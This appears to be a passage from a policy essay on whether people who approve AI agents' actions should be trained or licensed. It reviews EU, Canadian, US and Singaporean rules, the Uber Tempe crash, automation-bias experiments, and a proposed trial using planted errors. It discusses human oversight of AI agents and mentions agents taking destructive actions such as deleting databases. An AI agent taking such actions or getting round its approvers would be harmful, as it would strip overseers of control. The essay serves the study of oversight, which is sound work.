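| Whom it covers | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf | The same people |
| Required result | A sufficient level, as far as possible | No specific level for any individual |

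The duty is therefore weaker but still compulsory. An employer that gives the people who approve its AI agents' actions no help with AI literacy still breaks the law. The confusion probably comes from the Commission's original proposal, which Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes as replacing the mandatory duty. Anyone who read about the proposal in November 2025 but not about the final text could easily think the duty had gone. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a German online-learning platform, correctly describes the final text as keeping the duty.

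The European Parliament and Council justify the change by arguing that a strict duty burdens employers, especially small ones, and would not suit every kind of organisation. They have a point, since the old wording applied to a florist using a chatbot to write advertisements as well as to a hospital. But they weakened the duty for both, when they could have kept the old wording for people who approve high-consequence actions.

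The practical loss is probably small, because the old duty required little. The Commission advised organisations in 2025 that they needed no certificate to comply and did not have to measure employees' knowledge. They could keep an internal record of training. The amended article requires more of the Commission and national governments, which must support employers' efforts. The Commission must also publish practical examples, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

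Even a demanding version of Article 4 would only partly prepare someone to approve an agent's actions. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A course might warn approvers that agents sometimes delete the wrong thing, but it wouldn't teach them to recognise that a particular command will also delete a database's backups.

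The penalties for ignoring Article 4 are also uneven. The Act sets large fines for breaching some articles but not this one, so national governments decide what an ordinary employer faces. But under the 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office supervises companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model, and it can fine them for breaching any provision that applies to them. Read literally, the rules mean that the maker of a popular agent risks a larger fine for neglecting its staff's AI literacy than most of its customers do for neglecting theirs.

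### The unfinished standard on human oversight

Companies usually learn what an EU product law requires in practice from technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one for Article 14, prEN 18229-1, which also covers record-keeping and transparency. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's official journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

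The standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council gave this as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an April 2026 paper that maps the rules for providers of agents, still relied on draft standards. Providers therefore have no settled way to show that an overseer can understand and stop their system.

The standard may not define a competent overseer, because under the Act, following a standard creates a presumption of compliance with the requirements for the system, such as Article 14, but not with the deployer's duties in Article 26. A good standard could still help indirectly, for instance by making providers test whether typical overseers notice the system's errors. Such tests would follow Laux and Ruschemeier's proposal to base the standards on behavioural research, and would give deployers some evidence about what training their overseers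 need.

### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's government has gone further than the EU in spelling out how much training an overseer needs. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds federal departments that use software to make or assist administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit or a visa. A department first fills in a questionnaire that scores the system's likely effects and places it at one of four levels. The department's duties then increase with the level:

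| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Human role | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system may decide alone | None |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone | Documents on how the system works |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision | Documents and completed courses |
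| IV | Very high; permanent and irreversible | A person must make the final decision | Documents, recurring courses and a means of checking completion |

Courses become compulsory at the level where a person must make the final decision. This is sensible because the department relies on that person to catch the system's mistakes. The level also depends partly on whether the effects can be undone, which the EU's list of high-risk purposes reflects only indirectly. If a company applied the same scale to an agent's actions, deleting a live database with no backup would probably fall at level III or IV, and deleting a temporary file at level I.

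The directive covers only administrative decisions, so it usually would not apply to an official who approves an agent's change to a government server. It also requires proof only that people have completed the training and sets no minimum score for detecting errors, so someone could attend a level IV course every year, learn nothing and still meet the requirement.

### The US rule for federal agencies

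The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but the White House's budget office sets rules for the government's own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to services, health, safety or critical infrastructure. The definition also covers effects on strategic assets, including sensitive government information. It therefore fits agents better than the European definition does, because an agent that could destroy such information might qualify even if it made no decisions about people.

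Agencies must make sure that the people who operate high-impact AI have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and repeated at intervals the agency chooses. Agencies must also provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. They had a year to comply, until April 2026, and must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example if following it would seriously obstruct critical work.

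The word "assessment" is the closest any of these rules comes to a competence test. It suggests that an agency should check whether its operators can do the job, not only whether they attended a course. But the memorandum sets no pass mark and doesn't describe what an assessment should involve, so an agency could probably satisfy it with a short quiz. The threat of having to switch off a system is a stronger incentive than anything in Canada's training rules, though the agency itself judges whether it complies.

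### Singapore's advice on checking the overseers

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but it is the only one of the four written for AI agents. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 after more than 60 companies commented. The framework recommends teaching overseers how agents commonly fail, for example by reasoning inconsistently or relying on an outdated policy. It also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

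The framework treats domain expertise as a separate need from AI literacy. IMDA's example is a person who has an agent write software by describing what they want in ordinary language, but who may not know enough about software engineering to judge whether the code is robust.

In one case study, X0PA, a company that sells recruitment agents, keeps a person in charge of shortlisting and final selection and trains recruiters on its agents' particular weaknesses. They learn that the agent may misread unusual career paths, that its assessments are less reliable for candidates with little recorded history, and that an interview agent can miss differences in communication style. These details can help a recruiter decide which recommendations to check closely, but a general warning that AI makes mistakes would not. The case study doesn't report whether recruiters catch more errors after the training.

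IMDA advises auditing overseers once they are at work by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and by looking for people whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Few refusals may mean that someone is approving everything, and very fast responses may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Neither the EU's Article 26 nor Canada's training rules require a comparable check on individual overseers.

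These measures are easy to collect, because the software can log every decision, but they are also easy to misread. When harmful requests are rare, a perfect approver and a careless one have almost the same refusal rate. Approval time can mislead too, since an expert may approve a familiar command quickly for good reason and a bored approver can wait 20 seconds before clicking. An employer can use the logs to decide whose work to examine, but measuring the hit rate still requires seeded errors.

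## Why make qualification compulsory instead of leaving it to employers?

An employer that wants good approvers can already train them, test them with planted errors and move the weak ones to other work. A law is only worth having if employers would otherwise do too little of this, or if a public qualification achieves something that no employer can. There are four arguments that one of these conditions holds, but they don't all support the same rule. Only the argument about approvers standing up to managers depends on a revocable licence.

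### Harm to people outside the company

1. A wrongly approved action often harms outsiders, such as customers whose records disappear.
2. A company will usually pay for better approvers only if the company itself saves more than it spends.
3. Companies will therefore spend too little on approvers, once we count the harm to everyone.
4. So the law should set a minimum.

Suppose training and testing approvers costs a company €20,000 a year and prevents one disastrous approval every ten years. The disaster would cost the company €100,000 and its customers €900,000. On average the programme saves the company €10,000 a year, so the company loses money by paying for it, even though it saves the company and its customers a combined €100,000 a year. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that oversight undercuts an agent's main attraction, its ability to work without people.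 The argument based on customers' losses does not apply when the company bears the whole loss, as when an employee lets an agent wipe the company's own test files.

Liability might fix the problem more cheaply. If the customers could recover their €900,000, the company would have good reason to pay for the training programme without a law requiring it. It could also choose something cheaper, such as better backups, whereas a training rule would make it pay for the programme regardless. US employers are already liable for harm caused by their negligence in selecting, training or supervising the people who act for them, according to the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US case law cited in Kolt (2026), *Governing AI Agents*. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, with liability depending on who could have prevented the harm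 and who has the resources to put it right.

But liability only changes a company's behaviour if victims can discover the harm, prove who caused it and collect. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a recruiter approved the rejection unread. The Restatement also limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. A start-up with only €50,000 has little reason to worry about the rest of a €900,000 claim. Insurance could pay the difference, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), an economic model of liability for failed AI oversight, describes insurers excluding generative AI from their cover starting in January 2026.

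European law leaves gaps too. Bauer notes that the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to prove that a product was defective, but it does little to help someone harmed by a careless approver when the product was not defective.

If companies can't pay for the harm they cause, lawmakers could make them buy insurance, which seems more direct than requiring training. The argument for compulsory qualification is stronger where no payment can undo the harm, or where the victim is unlikely to find out who caused it.

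### Care that outsiders can't see

1. People affected by an approval can't tell how carefully the approver checked it.
2. They therefore can't reward companies with careful approvers or avoid the others.
3. Careful companies pay for something that wins them no customers, so they have little reason to keep paying.
4. So the law should set a standard on behalf of people who can't judge for themselves.

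A loan refusal letter reads the same whether the approver spent ten minutes on the case or two seconds. Bauer adds that overseers get worse at catching errors when the AI system is good, presumably because they have few errors to practise on.

One answer is that customers can hold the organisation to account, so they don't need to judge the approver themselves. A bank's customer can complain to the bank, sue it or leave it. The bank can then examine the approver's logs and test the approver with planted errors, which no customer could do.

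Leaving qualification to employers works for people who chose the organisation and know that something went wrong, because they can go elsewhere. Job applicants can't apply for the same job through a more careful recruiter, and pedestrians don't choose which company's test cars they encounter. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU AI Act entitles some people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them. But an applicant who learns that an AI system ranked their application still knows little about how closely anyone checked the ranking.

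Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can't see an overseer's competence either. The regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but Bauer considers this poor evidence of competence. He cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Bauer would rather rely on a company's promise to pay if its work fails, because a company whose staff couldn't catch failures would lose heavily by making that promise. But if a client can prove only half of the failures, the company must promise twice the loss for the client to break even on average. According to Bauer, American law would reduce that payment to ordinary compensation. The promise also wouldn't help the job applicant, who isn't the client.

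He is probably too pessimistic about regulators. A regulator could require approvers to judge a set of requests containing planted errors, which would measure their skill more directly than attendance records. This argument therefore supports a competence test much more than compulsory training. Where people can choose between companies, voluntary certification might inform them just as well, without barring anyone from the work.

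### The power to refuse a manager

1. An approver often works for someone who wants the action to go ahead.
2. Refusing may cost an employee their job, while approving usually costs them nothing.
3. A licensed professional who approves something dangerous could lose the right to do that work anywhere.
4. So licensed approvers would refuse more dangerous actions.

A manager might tell a database administrator to approve a risky change because a client is waiting, and offer to take responsibility for it. An administrator without a licence may well give in, but one who has a licence can reply that the manager has no power to protect it.

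A licence gives its holder no authority inside a company. If the holder refuses a request, a manager can send it to a more compliant licence-holder or change the settings to let the software act without approval.

The law can give the approver that authority separately from any qualification. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) quotes the US aviation rule that the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. A pilot's power to overrule others comes from that rule, not from passing the exams. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires overseers to have authority, but it doesn't require them to hold a licence. However, Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as not obliging deployers to put in place the oversight measures that providers specify. On that reading, a company could give its overseer the authority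 to stop an action without building in a pause that gives them time to use it.

To make approvers independent, lawmakers would have to forbid certain actions without the approver's consent and protect approvers from dismissal for refusing. Those two rules would make even an unlicensed approver fairly independent. A licence would add a personal reason to refuse, provided the licensing body disciplined people who gave in to pressure. It would do less for ordinary users who approve their own agents' actions, because the pressure on them comes mostly from their own impatience.

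### A name to hold responsible

1. Several parties shape what an agent does, including the model's developer, the agent's maker, the employer and the user.
2. After an accident each can blame the others, which Kolt calls the "many hands problem".
3. A qualified person who consented to the action can't plead ignorance.
4. So requiring a named, qualified approver makes responsibility clear.

Responsibility can be clear and still fall on the wrong person. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

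One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who made the fatal mistake of raising the nose when they needed to lower it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, and the controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing.

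Elish thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because the rules for certifying autopilots encourage it. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can officially have failed. Compulsory certification of approvers could have the same effect, because an agent's maker could say that its software had asked for approval and a qualified person had given it.

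Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the manufacturer was blamed. An approver with a certificate in recognising dangerous commands would find it harder to argue that they could not have known, even if the screen had hidden the important facts.

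### The trained driver in Tempe

Elish also discusses the first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving test car. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal blame.

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, as a Volvo running Uber's self-driving system approached at about 45 mph. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the safety driver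 to step in. The driver had been looking down for about five seconds and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The driver was well qualified. She held an ordinary driving licence, which was all Arizona required. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included practice on a closed track, with motorised dummies simulating jaywalking pedestrians. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, then work with a mentor. She had also taken refresher classes, completed that test route 73 times in self-driving mode and received an award for her performance. The NTSB concluded that licensing, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

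The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. According to records, the phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said she was looking at work messages on a different phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

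The investigators also found that Uber's weak safety culture had contributed:

- About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars.
- Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers, although she spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down.
- The car switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

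Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020 and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. But the prospect of paying a settlement had not led Uber to supervise its drivers properly. We can't infer from one crash how many others the fear of liability prevents.

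The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had real control over the outcome and neglected her main task, so much of the blame was fair. But Uber made several of the decisions that left safety depending on her attention, and no one at the company faced charges. Her training may have helped on her earlier trips, but it didn't keep her watching the road. Unlike Vasquez, who got no warning from Uber's system, an approver at least receives a request when a decision is due.

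Someone who favours naming a responsible person can reply that others can be held responsible too. A law could hold the approver accountable for careless consent and the company for the conditions it created, and could prevent the company from reducing its liability by employing a qualified approver. Under Kolt's test of who could have prevented the harm and who can pay, Uber would be responsible as well as its driver. This defends recording who approved an action, but it gives little reason to require a qualification, because the driver in Tempe would have been just as easy to identify without her three-week course.

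### The "AI driver's licence"

*The AI Driver's Licence*, an online policy proposal from the period when GPT-4o was among the leading models, would make users of advanced AI qualify before they could use it. It suggests defining "advanced" as whatever the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Companies offering these systems would have to check that their users held a licence, and both could face penalties. The proposal compares its scheme with existing ones, including a certificate from the training provider CITI that some institutions require before they share patient data with researchers:

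| | CITI research certificate | UK driving licence | Proposed AI licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | CITI | Government | An international body, such as the standards organisation ISO |
| Who issues it | CITI | Government | Independent organisations |
| Who enforces it | The institution that requires it | Police and government | Governments |
| What applicants must pass | An online exam | Theory, driving and eyesight tests | An online test |
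| Time needed | About 5 hours | 3 to 6 months | 5 to 12 hours |

One international standard would save each government from writing its own. Letting independent organisations issue the licence should keep it cheap, and according to the proposal, the cheapest and most convenient versions should do best. This is also a weakness, because it could favour issuers with easy tests. The proposal relies on government audits to keep the issuers honest.

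The proposal cites the economist Chang Ma's rule that self-regulation is better when an industry's advantage in knowledge over the government outweighs the harm to outsiders and the effects of monopoly. Under this rule, whether to leave approvers' qualifications to employers depends on the actions being approved. An employer knows far more than a regulator about its own test files, and mistakes with them hurt nobody else. It also knows more about its hiring, but the harm to outsiders could easily outweigh that advantage.

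The proposal is mainly intended to reduce malicious use and organisational failures, which are accidents caused by human error in complex systems. A short course might well reduce the accidents. It would do little to stop a malicious user, who could complete the 12 hours of study, and the proposal excludes background checks because they would make the scheme slower and more expensive. A register of licence-holders might at least help investigators after an incident.

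The proposal would license users in general, with one class of licence for all high-risk systems. A recruiter who reads an agent's ranking would need the same licence as one who approves 500 rejections. The licence would not give either of them authority to refuse a manager. A programmer who approves changes to a live database would probably not need a licence, because programming agents are mostly outside the high-risk category. The proposal gives a rough estimate of 5 to 12 hours of training and leaves the syllabus for later. By comparison, Uber's course took at least three weeks and prepared people to oversee a single system.

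## Does training help people catch AI errors?

Doctors with 20 hours of AI training made worse diagnoses when ChatGPT gave them wrong advice, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025). The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the training helped. The few experiments that varied people's preparation suggest that practising on a system's mistakes helps more than being told that it makes them. Most of these experiments are small, several are old, and none involved approving an AI agent's actions.

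### Forty-four trained doctors

The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors' course had covered what large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Qazi and colleagues randomly chose half the doctors to receive suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other half received unaltered suggestions. Three other doctors graded the answers without knowing which set of suggestions each doctor had received.

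The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap widened to 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

Those averages understate the effect of a bad suggestion, because the flawed group got bad suggestions in only half of its cases. If the planted errors did no harm in the three cases without them, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points across all six cases means a gap of about 23 points in the other three. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, adds that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably larger among those who did.

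Qazi and colleagues randomised the errors but not the training. FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists at least 10 hours of AI training as an entry requirement. If untrained doctors would have scored 60% with the same flawed advice and 84.9% with clean advice, the course cut the damage by about half. If they would have matched the trained doctors' 73% with flawed advice, the course had no effect. The results are consistent with both possibilities, so they show only that a large problem remained after 20 hours of training.

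Other medical trials also lack an untrained comparison group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 doctors, all trained in using AI, although it started from the premise that nobody knew whether such training improved diagnosis. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of on-screen prompts, also recruited only AI-trained doctors. Researchers may consider it irresponsible to give ChatGPT to untrained doctors, even with fictitious patients, but without an untrained group they can't measure how much the training helps.

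In a published reply to Qazi and colleagues' trial, Zwaan and colleagues argue that wrong information from any source has a similar effect. The trial can't rule this out, because no doctor received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. Goulas and colleagues' experiment with Greek teachers mostly supports this argument, because the teachers deferred to a colleague's wrong mark nearly as much as to an AI system's.

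If Zwaan and colleagues are right, the weakness lies in how people treat any confident suggestion, so a course about AI may address the wrong problem. The weakness would be no less dangerous in an approver, who may receive an agent's proposals all day, whereas a doctor consults a colleague occasionally.

### What a warning can do

The simplest form of preparation is a warning of a sentence or two on the screen. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments that used a simple imitation of medical diagnosis. Participants looked at pictures of cells and decided whether a fictitious patient had a fictitious disease, based on whether there were more dark or light cells. After passing a short practice round, they classified 60 samples with an AI system's suggestions and then 25 without.

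The AI system was wrong about 10 of the 60 samples, all of the same type, in which one colour had a narrow 60–40 majority. It was right about the samples in which the other colour had the same majority. Comparing people's responses to the two types can show whether a warning helped them reject bad suggestions or only made them reject more suggestions of every kind.

The first experiment had 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some neither. The second and third had 198 and 243 participants recruited online. Half of those in the second experiment read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased, and the third experiment repeated the comparison. The table averages across the small variations within each group:

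| Experiment and message | Wrong suggestions followed | Correct suggestions rejected on mirror-image samples | Same mistake after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: neither | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |

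The warning worked best in the second experiment, where people followed far fewer wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the correct ones, so it made them more discerning and not just more suspicious. In the third experiment, the same wording made a difference of only three points, which could easily be chance. The average improvement across the two is about eight points, which is probably a fairer guide than either result alone.

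The first experiment provides weaker evidence than the table suggests. The "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the group with no information only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, and its advantage over the "80% correct" group could be due to chance. This is too little evidence to justify rewriting every warning label, though stating the error rate is easy.

A further group in the third experiment read the warning but worked without AI from the start. They misjudged only 4% of the samples that the AI system got wrong, while people who had the warning and the AI misjudged 32%. The task was therefore well within people's ability, and the wrong suggestions led them astray. (The system did help on the mirror-image samples, where people working alone made 13% errors and people with its advice made 3% to 5%.)

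In the third experiment, 81% of the people who had AI suggestions and no warning said they had noticed errors. The group's average estimate of the system's error rate was 19%, close to the actual 17%. A lesson that mainly teaches that AI makes mistakes would have told most of them something they already knew. This is a problem for the EU's AI literacy duty, because an employer could easily meet it with such a lesson.

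Vicente and Matute also argue that a warning keeps people from repeating the AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In the third experiment, warned participants made fewer of these mistakes than unwarned ones, but the direct comparison between the groups was inconclusive. Each participant took part in a single online session of about 14 minutes, so the experiments didn't test whether a warning still works the next day. An approver who saw the same message above every request would probably stop reading it.

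### Briefings and courses

A briefing can go further than a warning by explaining how people go wrong and what to do about it. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared briefings in a simple flight simulator. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the details.

The 144 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. An automated aid announced events and indicated which button to press. It was usually right, but six times it gave a wrong instruction and six times it failed to announce an event. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always correct, so they could always check the aid against them.

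Some participants were told that they could check the aid against the gauges, and others that they must. A third group was told that they must, that people tend to rely too much on such aids, which two errors this causes and how to avoid each.

Students with the first set obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check obeyed 3.31, which was not reliably better, and those briefed on automation bias obeyed 2.59. The briefing took only a few minutes and raised the share of wrong instructions that students resisted from 36% to 57%, a substantial gain. But briefed students still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions, even though evidence against those instructions was on the same screen.

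The order to check, which a company might include in its policy for approvers, achieved little. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no detectable effect either.

Working in pairs didn't help the students, which is relevant to the EU's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. But the study is an imperfect test of that rule, because the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, and the two shared one set of controls.

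The briefing did not reduce the other kind of error, missing unannounced events. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six, whatever their instructions. A briefing might therefore help people reject an agent's bad requests, since approving one resembles obeying a wrong instruction. It seems less promising for noticing what an agent has done without asking, which is more like catching an unannounced event.

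Skitka doesn't report how often each group ignored correct instructions, so the briefed students may simply have become warier of everything the aid told them. They also took the test straight after the briefing.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a well-known 2010 review of the field, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is right if "prevented" means eliminated, but instruction can still help, since the students who heard about automation bias did better than the others.

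Few controlled studies have tested longer courses on today's AI systems. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop that explained how language models work and fail, then gave them practice in judging and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which sometimes lacked information the chatbot needed.

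Pupils who took the workshop rejected 48.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 33.3% in the other group. They also rejected slightly more of the good ones (25.6% compared with 20.8%), though that difference could be due to chance. When they did use a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, about twice as often as the others. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also corresponded more closely to the quality of the prompt, and their final marks were a little higher.

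These results are encouraging for two hours of teaching, and the two-day delay is longer than in the laboratory experiments. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the classes may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less diligent, their absence makes the workshop look more effective than it was. The workshop also combined explanation with practice, so we can't tell which helped. And a 2025 preprint that Aru co-wrote reports that an AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance.

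Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and thinking habits poorly predicted what they did, which is a reason for caution about courses that measure success with a questionnaire. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), for instance, describes an exercise in which adults played the part of a language model going through its training. Afterwards they rated their AI literacy at 55.2, against 51.4 in a control group that did a different activity. Their trust in AI fell, but it fell almost as much in the control group. The study was about resisting persuasion, and neither rating measures whether people would catch more errors.

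Training can also increase trust in AI. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* tested general practitioners and internists before and after AI training. The share who thought that AI, used well, was more than 80% accurate in diagnosis and treatment planning nearly tripled. The paper presents this as a good result, and it may well be an improvement for doctors who had been ignoring good advice. But it could be harmful for approvers, because someone who has just learned how capable an agent is has less reason to check its requests closely. Training bought from the agent's maker will probably increase trust in this way.

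### Practice with a system that fails

Practice, unlike a briefing, makes the trainee deal with a failure before it matters. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two directly in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), a study of 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

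All the students learned that the aid could fail and were warned to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it gave no alert during two of the ten practice faults. These students had to record every fault they saw, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute unit.

During the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to announce the tenth. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. With about ten people in each group, the true difference could be much smaller or larger, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

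When the aid missed another fault a little later, the gap had almost disappeared, with 22% of the students without practice overlooking it, against 18% of those with practice. The unpractised students had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training. Practice is still safer than learning on the job, though an employer could cite this result in favour of the latter. An approver's first real failure may delete the customer database, whereas a failure in a practice session does no harm.

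The aid then made a different kind of mistake: it reported the last fault but misdiagnosed it. About three-quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and those who had practised did no better than the rest. They had learned not to rely on the aid to report every fault, but they still trusted its diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), that found the reverse pattern. Trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during practice went on to check its diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told it might fail, but they were no more watchful while the aid was silent. Practice therefore seems to teach people about the particular failures they have met. If the same holds for AI agents, an approver who has practised catching reckless deletions may still approve a command that leaks a password.

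The practised students' vigilance required extra work. While nothing was wrong, they looked up about 19 pieces of information a minute, compared with about 14 for the other students. The paper doesn't report whether the practised students also rejected more correct diagnoses. It also can't separate the effect of encountering failures from the effect of the experimenter's feedback, because the same students had both.

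Checking more information doesn't always help people catch errors. In a later experiment on a similar simulator, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had first opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. Students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it had spent no longer on them than usual.

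Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that the most promising approach is to get people to verify more. A trainer might then teach approvers always to open the details before they click, and use the software's logs to check that they did, but the 11 students would have passed that check. It is harder for trainees to pass without paying attention when they are assessed on whether they caught the error, which is a good reason for companies to build practice around planted errors instead of a checklist.

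Manzey and colleagues also found that experiencing an aid's failure changes how people treat it more than a run of good advice does. That suggests the benefits of practice might last through a period without failures. But their longest test lasted about two hours, and an approver might go months without seeing a dangerous request. Practice on a closed track didn't keep Uber's driver in Tempe alert. Nobody has measured how quickly the effect of practice wears off when dangerous requests are that rare.

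### A trial for people who approve agents' actions

A fairly simple trial could find out whether training works for approvers. It would recruit people who already approve agents' actions at work and randomly divide them into three groups:

- The first spends an hour on something useful but unrelated, such as keyboard shortcuts.
- The second spends the hour on a lecture about how agents fail and how automation bias works.
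- The third spends the hour judging approval requests, some with planted errors, and learns after each one whether it was right.

Giving everyone an hour matters because attention alone may make people try harder. If approvers on the same team would share what they learned, the researchers should assign whole teams, which would take more people.

The test should then take place during ordinary work, using the same harmless text swap that Anthropic's vendor used. Participants would agree beforehand that this might happen in the coming months. The dangerous request has to be rare, because people who expect one every few minutes will be far more alert than usual.

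Each person should face only one dangerous request. The spacecraft experiment suggests that facing a planted error is itself practice, so testing the same people again would obscure the differences between the groups. To find out how long the effects of training last, the researchers could test half of each group the day after the session and the other half three months later.

That makes six sets of people. Suppose untrained approvers stop 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and the researchers want a good chance (80%) of detecting a rise to 25%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% risk of a false positive, gives the number needed in each set:

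$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.136 \times 0.864 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{(0.25 - 0.136)^2} \approx 185$$

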